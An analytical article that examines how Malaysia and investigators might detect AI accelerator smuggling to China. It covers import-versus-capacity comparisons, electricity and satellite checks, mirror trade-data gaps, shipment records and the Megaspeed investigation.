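Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and has not made data centres disclose who uses them, so its government has also had to guess at much of how imports compare with what declared data centres can hold. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law that would require applicants to build data centres to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they are importing, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Vanguard USA (2026), citing the national news agency Bernama, adds electricity use to the list and reports that 55 of the 117 approved projects have begun operating.

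Johari's reason was that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs as if to fill it, and then re-exported them. A tenant using this kind of evasion has a real address and lease, so it would pass a paperwork check. But its space would use almost no electricity, and comparing GPU imports with power use would expose the mismatch.

The minister also wants to charge operators for electricity they reserve but do not use, so a data centre that books 100 MW and uses 50 would pay for all 100. According to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026), the aim is to stop operators from reserving power that they will not need for one to three years. The charge has nothing to do with smuggling, but it would make the comparison of imports with declared capacity more accurate. Reserved power is often the only figure available for a new site, and operators would have less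 reason to inflate it if they had to pay for it.

The plan has two gaps. First, Johari has since said that operators need to declare only GPUs that fall under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Other accelerators will use electricity without appearing in the declarations, so an operator whose Nvidia chips have been moved elsewhere could attribute its power use to exempt hardware. Second, many operators run colocation sites, where they supply the building, power and cooling and the tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in the same article that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computers. The importer may be the tenant, in which case a law that required only operators to declare GPUs would put the duty on the wrong company.

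The timetable is also uncertain. The Straits Times reports that the Digital Ministry expects to put its Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill before Parliament in 2027. Lowyat.NET's *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law* says the disclosure law is a separate bill. If so, the 2027 date may not apply to it. Meanwhile, the trade ministry is checking with customs whether chips already imported have since left the country. On 30 November, Johari urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers. Nvidia's list would allow imports to be measured in chips instead of dollars, at least for its direct sales.

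### Can electricity use reveal a chip count?

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that the idea has merit but that accelerators vary too much in their actual power use. It warns that the law could fail without physical audits, and considers it "virtually impossible" to work out how many accelerators a site has from its electricity use alone. It also notes that the minister did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers.

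The objection is right that a power reading can't establish how many chips are present. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 H100s, which would need about 34 MW at full load, and the meter reads 25 MW. All the chips may be present and working at three-quarters of full load, or 14,800 may be running at full load while the other 5,200 are in Shenzhen. The reading is the same in both cases, and a different cooling system or a batch of newer chips would change it by more than the missing servers do.

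But if the meter shows 3 MW, 20,000 H100s could hardly be switched on. That is enough power for fewer than 1,800 of them at full load, and idle servers use electricity too. The operator would have to explain where the chips are. They might be in crates because a hall is behind schedule, and an inspector could go and look. Electricity data can therefore reveal a nearly empty site, the case Johari described, but not the removal of a quarter of the servers.

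A dishonest operator could run other machines to raise the meter reading, though at 30 MW that would be expensive. Physical inspection can be fooled by machines that don't work. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that US prosecutors accuse the Supermicro defendants of setting out non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. A replica passes a visual count but uses no electricity, so someone with both the count and the meter reading would have noticed the mismatch.

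### What satellites and the grid can add

Chips that exceed declared capacity may be in an undeclared data centre in the same country. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably identify data centres that use more than about 10 MW, because a site of that size needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one. Smaller data centres are harder to identify. At about 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a data centre of about 100 kW fits in a 12-metre container.

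Their threshold rests on one classifier, a program that detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They estimate that 10 MW can power about 10,000 H100s. If we use Nvidia's power figure for a whole server and add cooling, the number is nearer 5,900.

Hiding the chips that Malaysia imported from January to April 2025 in sites of under 10 MW would have taken more than 30 sites. That is possible, but each site needs a building, a grid connection and staff. If a search of satellite images found no large unknown data centre, it would be considerably more likely that the chips had left the country or were still in warehouses. The images show only the outside, though, and a finished building with chillers on the roof may contain 10,000 accelerators or none. Infrared images can help, because working servers give off heat that is difficult to mask, according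 to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

Electricity companies can see a site's pattern of power use, which satellites can't. A data centre uses power at a steady rate day and night, unlike an office or a shop. Cryptocurrency mines and cold stores do much the same, so a steady load is a reason to visit a site but doesn't prove that it is a data centre. Malaysia's state-run utility, Tenaga Nasional, supplies the peninsula, so the government could fairly easily compare meter readings from 55 operating sites with their declarations. A foreign government would need Malaysia's cooperation or spies to get those readings.

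National totals are much less precise. Data centres' share of Malaysia's electricity reached a record 9.3% in the second week of August 2026, compared with the average of 7%, and the head of the Energy Commission attributed the rise to cooling in hot weather. Weather is unlikely to explain all of it, because if the servers had used no more power than before, cooling and other overheads would have had to more than double to raise the share that far. New machines probably account for much of the rise, but the published figure doesn't separate their effect from that of the heat. Lianhe Zaobao's *马国数据中心扩张 今年全国用电量料增5%* (2026) puts national demand at more than 21 GW. Applying 9.3% to that gives almost 2 GW, while applying it to the peninsula's average load gives 1.5 GW. The difference could power more than 250,000 H100s.

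### Customs data in proposals for an AI treaty

Wasil and colleagues also propose this comparison as a way to check whether countries are keeping an agreement that limits AI training runs or data centres. Customs data is one of ten methods they list, and governments could use it without the consent of the country under suspicion. The researchers write that a sudden surge of high-performance GPUs into a region, "far exceeding the known requirements of declared facilities in that region", would indicate non-compliance.

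That is too strong for current trade data, since in the Malaysian case nobody can say whether the imports exceeded the requirements. An agreement would help, because its members would have to declare their sites and chips, and the declarations would replace the guesses in the table above. But customs data would still miss chips that never cross a border. Wasil and colleagues list domestic manufacture and the use of older chips as ways around the method. Most proposals focus on the United States and China, and China makes its own accelerators.

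Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could do the work of one big data centre. On Nvidia's figures, 5,000 H100s need about 6.4 MW before cooling, which is close to the size at which satellite detection starts to fail. Scher and Thiergart propose using declarations and inspections to establish where all the chips are at one moment, then keeping them under watch. For the balance, this means inspectors would count the opening stock once and record every movement after that.

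Two proposals from 2025 describe how chip sales and ownership could be recorded. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) suggests a global registry in which chipmakers would report their production and sales, with a separate record of who holds each high-performance chip afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would have national authorities collect several years of sales records from chip designers, including Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell, then compare them with the clusters that owners have declared. The draft agreement would require monitoring of groups as small as 16 H100s. These fit in two servers that together draw 20 kW, too little for satellites or grid operators to detect, so authorities would have to rely on the records to find them.

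In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want states to rely mainly on devices in or attached to the chips, and on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They class satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements, but they treat hidden data centres as a problem that any agreement has to solve. Meters and network taps at declared sites cannot monitor chips installed elsewhere.

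Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven included a registry of chip locations, but only two, Wasil and colleagues' and the 2025 draft agreement, included detecting illegal chip trade. They argue that if a registry tracked every new chip from the factory, governments would need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began. That search would be hard because, by their estimate, roughly a million chips have no traceable owner, enough for several of the largest clusters if one country held them. Customs records from past years would be among the few ways to narrow down where those chips went.

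Avellar and Grunewald apply the idea to single shipments. An auditor would take a sample of exported chips and check the licence application against the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. Avellar and Grunewald rate such document checks as having low effectiveness by themselves, because a determined smuggler can forge the papers. They also point out that BIS's figures add up what exporters have shipped to a customer over time but leave out re-exports and retirements, so the US government's records do not show what the customer still has.

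### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have made this kind of comparison for decades. They take a plant's opening inventory, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with a physical count. They call any difference "material unaccounted for". At reactors, they mostly count items. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts fuel assemblies and rods and assumes that each contains a fixed and known amount of fissile material. The alternative, bulk accountancy, estimates the total mass from measurements.

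Accelerators suit item counting well because each server has a serial number and nothing is lost in processing. But the balance used for Malaysia relies on the number of chips that sites could power instead of the physical count a nuclear inspector would use. Much of the uncertainty in the table comes from that substitution.

The IAEA also receives trade reports. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the agency introduced in 1997, states report their exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, including the quantity, date and intended place of use. The agency can then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery. The list includes centrifuges, which enrich uranium, so these reports are a closer parallel to chip trade data than uranium accounting is. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares AI chips to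 centrifuges because both process a material rather than being the material processed.

Chips are harder to control than uranium and plutonium mainly because they don't give off radiation that detectors at a port can pick up, so border officers depend on the declaration and on opening boxes. However, some steps in making chips have only one supplier, so a registry could start from very few factories. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a scheme in which those factories would report their advanced chips and chip-making machines much as nuclear plants report their material, but labels it hypothetical, not a policy suggestion. Until such a scheme exists, the closest thing to a trade report on accelerators is the record that customs offices at both ends of a shipment usually make for their own purposes.

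## Comparing the exporter's records with the importer's

A server that travels openly from Malaysia to China should appear in both Malaysia's export statistics and China's import statistics. The difference between the two countries' figures is called a mirror gap. A trader who hides a shipment from one customs service may have no reason to hide it from the other, so a large gap can point to trade that one country has missed. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of how much spare power Malaysia's data centres had, which was the weakest part of the estimate of unexplained chips.

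Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. If the missing $3.2 billion was all AI servers, it would represent about 94,000 accelerators at $34,000 each. Depending on the mix of models, that is between a seventh and a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of all chip smuggling into China. Juniewicz calls the figures "consistent with" smuggling, which is suitably cautious because such gaps have many other causes.

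### The method's origin in tax evasion

Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used mirror data to study importers who cheated on tax. A company bringing goods into China could save money by understating their value, or by declaring them as something with a lower tax rate. Exporters in Hong Kong, a free port with almost no tariffs, had much less to gain from lying. Fisman and Wei therefore measured, product by product, how far China's reported imports fell short of Hong Kong's reported exports:

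*evasion gap = log(exports Hong Kong reported) − log(imports China reported)*

The gap is measured in logarithms, which makes it proportional, so a product with little trade can be compared with one that has a lot. Each extra percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3% wider. If Hong Kong reported the same exports of two products and China taxed one of them 10 points more heavily, China would, on that estimate, report importing about a quarter less of that product than of the other.

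The gap for a product also tended to be wider when similar products carried lower taxes, which suggests that some importers declared goods as similar, lower-taxed products. In an earlier draft, Fisman and Wei found a stronger effect when they measured quantities instead of values, which makes sense because relabelling a crate removes it from the count under its true code, while undervaluing it does not.

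Freight costs, late paperwork and clerical errors can cause a gap for any product, but there is no obvious reason for them to grow with the tax rate. The correlation between the gaps and the tax rate was therefore much better evidence of cheating than the size of any single gap.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, journalists and economists applied the same idea to sanctioned goods. European exports to some of Russia's neighbours, such as Kyrgyzstan, rose steeply, but the neighbours' import figures did not include all of the goods. Most likely, some of the missing goods had been diverted to Russia in transit.

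In both of these cases the exporting country recorded more than the importing country. In trade between Malaysia and China, the importing country records more because the seller has something to hide.

### Why Chinese customs might record a smuggled server

A server that was exported illegally can still be imported legally. US export controls apply to the original seller and to anyone who re-exports the machine, but Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips within China is not illegal. Beijing discourages companies from buying American accelerators, but Tom's Hardware cites multiple reports that the authorities often ignore grey-market imports.

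Declaring a server honestly also costs the Chinese buyer little. China charges no tariff on servers, and a business can usually deduct the value-added tax it pays at the border from the tax on its own sales. To do so it needs the customs receipt, which a buyer who smuggled the server in would not have.

The seller in Malaysia has more reason to avoid a record. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit before high-performance AI chips of American origin can leave the country, The Straits Times reports. Even before that, a reseller whose contract barred resale to restricted destinations would not have wanted an export form that named a buyer in China. Gigabyte, whose rack of Blackwell chips turned up in Shanghai, told reporters that it had signed agreements of this kind and would stop supplying the Malaysian customer if it confirmed a breach, according to The Rakyat Post.

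If sellers were hiding servers mainly to avoid needing a permit, the gap should have widened after the July 2025 permit rule. If it was just as wide in 2024, either contracts and fear of American investigators were enough to make sellers hide their shipments, or the two customs services were counting differently all along.

Smuggling through Singapore may leave no gap between the exporter's records and the importer's. Singapore's government says that it does not enforce unilateral US export controls, although it prosecutes fraud, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Its police have charged four people and four companies with falsely telling suppliers, including Dell and Supermicro, that Singapore-based firms would be the end users of servers. A buyer in such a scheme lies to the server maker but can still fill in the export declaration truthfully, and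 both countries would then record the trade.

The gap could also shrink while smuggling continued. If Chinese officials began to seize American chips at the border, importers as well as exporters would have a reason to hide them, and neither country's figures would include them.

### Innocent reasons for the two figures to differ

Import values normally include the cost of freight and insurance up to the border, while export values leave them out. AI servers are expensive for their weight, so the difference should matter less than for most goods. Even an allowance of 10% on Malaysia's $0.6 billion would account for only $60 million, or about 2% of the gap. Where declarations list freight and insurance separately, an analyst can subtract them.

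Timing also explains little of the gap. A server that leaves Malaysia on 30 December and clears Chinese customs on 3 January falls into different years in the two sets of figures. But China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a whole month's delay would account for 5% of the gap. If trade was growing, the delay would make China's total too small. Shifting one country's figures by a month would show how much the gap depends on timing.

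#### Goods that go through Hong Kong

The two countries also use different rules for which trading partner to record for a shipment. China attributes an import to the country where the goods were made, and Malaysia attributes an export to the destination the exporter named. If a server assembled in Johor goes to a warehouse in Hong Kong and then to Shenzhen, Malaysia correctly records an export to Hong Kong, and China correctly records an import from Malaysia.

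This could explain a large part of the gap. Malaysia exported $985 million of computers to Hong Kong in 2022, according to OEC, a website that compiles trade statistics. That was more than double the previous year's total, and more than Malaysia exported to anywhere except the United States. The United States restricted the A100 and H100 only in the last months of 2022, so smuggled accelerators can't account for most of that trade. Two years at the same rate would come to almost $2 billion, or about 60% of the gap. The OEC figure covers all kinds of computers, though, and some presumably stayed in Hong Kong or went to other countries.

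Hong Kong publishes its re-exports by country of origin, so an analyst can check how many Malaysian-made computers it sent on to the mainland. Chinese import declarations also record the country the goods were shipped from, separately from their country of origin. If most of the $3.8 billion came directly from Malaysia, transit through Hong Kong doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of records. If most of it came through Hong Kong, Malaysian exporters probably did declare the servers, but the exports could still be illegal, since restricted chips have also reached China by that route.

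The origin rule can also hide smuggling. China records a server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan, provided the buyer declares its origin correctly. Comparing Malaysia's records with China's would miss that server, so the true value of smuggled servers passing through Malaysia could be higher than $3.2 billion.

#### Goods in transit and re-exports

Trade statistics generally leave out goods in transit, and smugglers have disguised servers as transit cargo. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The shippers had declared them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit destination, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. Officers seized 30 servers there in October that were also officially in transit. Associated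 Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that customs officials link both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts.

The permit rule also covers transit, so these routes were illegal even though the goods would never have entered Malaysia's trade statistics. A lawful transit shipment would produce the same gap, but an analyst can tell the two apart by checking records from the country where the goods started. In a lawful transit, the air waybill names the Chinese buyer from the beginning, and the first country records an export to China. If an exporter in Taiwan, for example, named a Malaysian buyer instead, Taiwan would record more exports to Malaysia than Malaysia recorded as imports. That second mirror gap would suggest that someone had changed the destination on the way.

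Re-exports, by contrast, formally enter Malaysia before they leave, and the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* includes them in the export total. If a Malaysian company imported servers and lawfully sold them to China, the $0.6 billion should therefore include those sales, unless the analyst mistakenly used the narrower figure for domestic products.

#### Different codes for the same machine

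Malaysia and China may also file the same machine under different codes, as Taiwan and the United States did. Adding the three main codes together, as the Federal Reserve economists did, would remove differences that come only from the choice of code.

Adding the codes for servers and parts together could also hide some smuggling. If a smuggler exports servers as "computer components" at their full value, they will appear in Malaysia's figures under the code for parts, and combining the codes will close the gap. It's best to calculate the gap both with and without parts. If it is wide for servers but disappears when parts are included, someone should check what Malaysia's "parts" were.

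#### Padded invoices and long-standing discrepancies

Chinese importers sometimes overstate what they paid for goods, because a larger invoice lets them move more money out of the country than its currency controls would otherwise allow. Goods that carry no tariff suit this purpose, since a higher declared price doesn't increase the duty. Dividing the declared value by the number of machines is a useful check. An ordinary server costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, while the 30 servers seized in October 2026 were worth about $400,000 each. If China's imports averaged $10,000 per machine, few could have been AI servers. An average in the millions would suggest either padded invoices or whole racks counted as single machines.

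Malaysia's trade figures have differed from those of China, Singapore and Japan for decades, by amounts that vary with the partner, the year and the type of goods. Some gap in the figures for servers is therefore normal, so the useful test is whether it grew when the incentive to smuggle did. An analyst could compare servers with laptops, which have a separate trade code and are mostly unaffected by the chip controls. If only the gap for servers widened after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, errors common to all trade figures would be an unlikely cause. Fisman and Wei applied the same reasoning to tax rates.

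The strength of the $3.2 billion figure depends mostly on the effects of the Hong Kong route, transit and the choice of codes, each of which could be large. But if an analyst added the codes together and still found a gap of billions of dollars for servers that came directly from Malaysia, that gap would be hard to explain without a great deal of undeclared trade.

### What individual shipment records show

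All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total. In 2024 Etron Vietnam Technologies sent consignments of eight and 16 A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong. Elb is a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, an electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai. Suzhou Etron seems to have obtained the chips through its own Vietnamese affiliate. The A100s had reached Vietnam from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan.

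In February and March 2025, a Malaysian freight company sent two consignments by air to a buyer in Chengdu. One was labelled "A100 GPU baseboard" and the other "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards, so the second label describes a product that doesn't exist. All Eyes on Wagner suggests that the label may have been a deliberate disguise, but a clerk's mistake seems at least as likely, since the label names the restricted chip. The freight company only arranged transport, so the records don't identify the seller. The investigators also found no trace of the buyer beyond its address.

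C4ADS (2026) did the same kind of work on a larger scale, covering 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. The goods included A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips, which Nvidia uses in its most powerful gaming cards of that generation. Tom's Hardware reports that ELB International, the company that had received the Vietnamese A100s, and Profit New Limited dominated the Hong Kong side of the trade.

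Profit New traded $8.7 million worth of chips on a single day in March 2025, almost two-thirds of the total that C4ADS found in three years. The more plausible reason for the hurry is the AI Diffusion Rule, which companies then expected to have to follow from May and which would have limited sales to the countries the chips were passing through. Tom's Hardware's explanation, that the company was probably preparing for the stricter US controls of April 2025, is doubtful because the April rule was aimed at the H20, and the A100 and H100 had needed a licence for China since 2022.

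Some of the expensive shipments had no entries for cost, insurance, weight or freight, and some had suspiciously round import values. A missing weight is odd because carriers need to know what a shipment weighs. But companies that sell trade data combine it from many sources and can lose fields in the process. The blanks would be more suspicious if ordinary electronics shipments in the same data had complete entries. Officials in India, one of the three transit countries, have not confirmed any comparable smuggling operation there, according to Outlook India.

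### Why the shipment total is so much smaller

The gap between Malaysia's and China's figures is about 240 times as large as the C4ADS total, even though C4ADS covered two more transit countries and an extra year. The two numbers cover largely different shipments. C4ADS could count a shipment only if a document named the chip, while the gap consists of goods that Malaysia did not record as server exports to China. A server declared as "computer components" therefore adds to the gap but not to the C4ADS total. A correctly declared H100 shipment adds to the C4ADS total but not to the gap, because both countries record it.

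The two figures also differ in the product codes they cover, because some of the goods in the shipment records were boards, which would not belong in a comparison of servers.

C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips. Individual criminal cases support this. The 30 servers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026 were worth $12.2 million, nearly as much as all 50 shipments in the C4ADS findings. That month, US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Outlook India reports that one of the shipments in the indictment, 27 servers worth about $7.6 million, went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer in China.

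The charges are unproven, but the case could help test the mirror method. Malaysian and Chinese officials could check whether their customs services recorded those 27 servers, and under which code. If China recorded them as servers from Malaysia and Malaysia had no matching export, that would be direct evidence that smuggling produces the kind of gap that Juniewicz found. If neither country recorded them, mirror data would miss at least one known smuggling route.

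## When one buyer orders more than its sites hold

The comparison for Malaysia was inconclusive mainly because nobody had counted the machines in its data centres. A single company is easier to check. Shipment records and suppliers' accounts give its purchases, and a supplier or an official can visit its sites and count:

*unaccounted chips = chips delivered − chips counted on site − documented resales*

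Journalists and investigators have made this comparison most thoroughly for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and for an unnamed company in the region that bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro. The Supermicro purchases led to criminal charges in the United States.

### Megaspeed's orders and the first visit

Megaspeed rents out accelerators to other companies. It emerged in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a New York Times investigation, used records from the trade-data platform ImportGenius to trace nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Most of the chips came from the US branch of a Chinese company under sanctions for providing technology to the Chinese military. When the reporters visited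 Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday, they found two employees.

At $34,000 per chip, $2 billion buys about 59,000 accelerators. Even if they were all H100s, they would need about 100 MW with cooling, a quarter of what all of Malaysia's data centres combined used in 2024. A new company can get that much power by renting halls from other operators, but an order this large is a good reason to ask to see the halls.

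In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia because of doubts about how much it had bought, according to an Arabic summary of the New York Times investigation, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Three people familiar with the inspection said Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes. US officials worried that Megaspeed could ship it elsewhere after the inspector left. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence. They passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia.

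The servers may still have been in boxes only because their hall was unfinished. A second visit a few months later could have shown whether this was so, because servers meant for local use should have been running by then.

### The gap of 50,000 chips

Megaspeed's imports kept growing after the visit. From Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 GPUs, imported between the company's launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary. Thairath reports that more than half of the chips were Blackwells. Nvidia began shipping Blackwells in quantity only around the end of 2024, so most of Megaspeed's chips probably arrived after the BIS official's visit. Running all 136,000 GPUs would take between 230 and 295 MW, including cooling.

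On 9 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that about 50,000 more chips had been delivered to Megaspeed than Nvidia had reported to the US government, according to a timeline in LB.ua's *Bloomberg: у Китаї виявили потужні чипи Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). If Bloomberg started from the same 136,000, Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 on visits to Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips would be worth about $1.7 billion.

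This figure is much better than the national estimates, because people counted machines instead of estimating their number from megawatts. It still depends on both totals covering the same period and the same places. If Nvidia finished counting in the summer of 2025, servers that arrived in the autumn would look missing. Nvidia would also have missed any machines in a warehouse or rented hall that Megaspeed did not show it. Megaspeed may also have lawfully resold some servers to a buyer in a third country. But the import total is a minimum, so the true gap could be larger.

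Power use makes a secret data centre less likely than the other explanations. Running 50,000 accelerators takes between 85 and 109 MW with cooling, so hiding them in sites too small for satellites to identify reliably would take at least nine sites. The chips could instead be in storage, as about 6,250 eight-GPU servers that use no electricity and would fit in a few warehouses. They could also be in large halls that belong to other operators, or in China. Epoch AI is careful about the possibility that they are in China, writing that Bloomberg's reporting "insinuates" a shortfall of tens of thousands of chips in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres.

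### Larger estimates and the Alibaba contracts

*The Information*, a technology news outlet, has since estimated that Megaspeed's network moved about 240,000 chips worth over $7 billion, according to Protos' *YouTube beat Wall Street to the Nvidia scandal*. That is about $29,000 per chip, within the range of prices in other transactions. The gap between this estimate and Nvidia's 86,000 doesn't show that 154,000 chips are missing. The network may include affiliated companies whose sites Nvidia never visited in its checks on Megaspeed, and chips that the network moved may be in legal data centres.

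Reuters found 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 in Megaspeed's internal files. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a Greek version of the story, puts their total at $13.3 billion. The approvals include equipment orders, customer prepayments, data-centre agreements and loans, so the same machine could be counted more than once, as a deposit and again as an order. The total therefore can't be compared with the $4.6 billion of imports. Reuters found nothing in the files to show that the hardware had reached China, who had used the computing power, or whether Chinese companies had used it remotely.

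Two entries concern Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a refundable prepayment of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, roughly ten times the price of an eight-GPU server, so the systems are almost certainly whole racks. At 72 chips per rack, the 615 systems would hold about 44,000 chips and the 440 systems about 32,000, though the two entries may cover some of the same systems.

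Both amended an existing agreement under which Megaspeed supplied computing power. Renting to a Chinese-owned company in this way was generally lawful at the time, but selling to one without a licence was not. If a customer pays billions in advance for named machines, investigators may ask whether it is renting them or buying them through someone else. According to Protos, the short seller Culper Research claimed in May 2026 that Alibaba had secretly financed Megaspeed. Culper had bet against Nvidia's shares, so it stood to gain from the claim. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

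Investigators need the contracts and bank records to settle this question, because counting the chips would not show who they were bought for. Every chip could be in Johor, running, with its serial number in order, and Megaspeed could still have broken the rules by buying them for Alibaba.

### What the companies and governments say

According to Crypto News Navigator, the Nvidia spokesperson who denied that the company had found any diversion also said that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China, had no Chinese shareholders, and ran a permitted cloud business. C4ADS, by contrast, uses Megaspeed as its example of opaque corporate ownership. By December 2026, Nvidia was saying that it was cooperating with congressional inquiries and had given Washington the documents it wanted on Megaspeed.

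Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing and calls the allegations of illegal transfers to Chinese customers baseless. It says that Alice Huang, the executive at the centre of the affair, left in August 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Nvidia планировала продать чипы связанной с Megaspeed фирме* (2026). On 12 November 2026 it announced it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs and assess its compliance with export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has cooperated with BIS inspections but has not disclosed how many GPUs it owns, which models they are, or whether BIS found violations.

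An inventory could close most of the gap if it listed serial numbers and the suppliers checked them against their sales records. A total alone would be weak evidence, because the company under suspicion is paying for the count.

Megaspeed has also been vague about where its sites are. According to LB.ua, in 2024 it presented its largest data centre to investors with an image of the Yangtze River Delta project, a data-centre development in Shanghai, without naming the country. A company at that development has confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent Nvidia hardware there, including the Blackwell rack that was found at the site. But an analyst who counted that data centre among Megaspeed's Southeast Asian sites would have made the gap between its orders and its declared capacity look smaller.

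Malaysia's trade ministry is examining whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, re-exported any of the processors and servers it had imported for local data centres. After months of work, officials had not established whether it had. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left Malaysia. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a smuggler would not have declared the shipment and Malaysia did not require a permit for such exports until July 2025. The 50,000-chip gap was found by counting machines, so the ministry would need its own count to resolve it.

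Singapore's police told the New York Times in 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of local law. Singapore's criminal charges so far are in a separate case, which now involves five people and six companies. In November 2026 prosecutors charged an executive of two firms, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, over the firms' purchase of 917 servers from Aperia International. They allege that the firms had reason to believe the servers were linked to crimes by Aperia.

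The 917 servers changed hands in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, about 22 at a time. A batch of 22 eight-GPU servers draws less than 230 kW, which an ordinary rented hall can supply, so comparing each order with the buyer's capacity would have raised no suspicion. The method works on companies that buy in bulk under one name, but a smuggler can avoid it by splitting the purchases.

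The US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed on 17 November 2026 that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Justice was leading a criminal investigation. The following week Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). BIS can list a company without a finding of guilt if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests.

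### Consequences at Nvidia

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after news organisations reported a relationship between him and Alice Huang (no relation). Some of the reports also described a US intelligence memo according to which China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her. US agencies disagree about her alleged links to Chinese intelligence, according to Vedomosti. Reuters could not independently confirm the reports, and Beijing has dismissed them as baseless. Jensen Huang returned to the post 11 days later. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that President Trump had assured the board that Jensen Huang had not violated national security laws.

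On 17 November, Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee compliance with national security requirements and export controls, including the risks of international shipments. Two days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company. His office is examining whether conduct by Nvidia or Jensen Huang could have led to the transfer of advanced chips or confidential information to China, and whether Nvidia misled investors about those risks.

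Freedom Bunker also reports that on 26 November Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. The site is a weak source for such a major claim, but if manufacturers did stop shipping, Taiwan's exports to the region should fall sharply in the December trade data, due in early January 2027.

### The Supermicro case: what prosecutors allege

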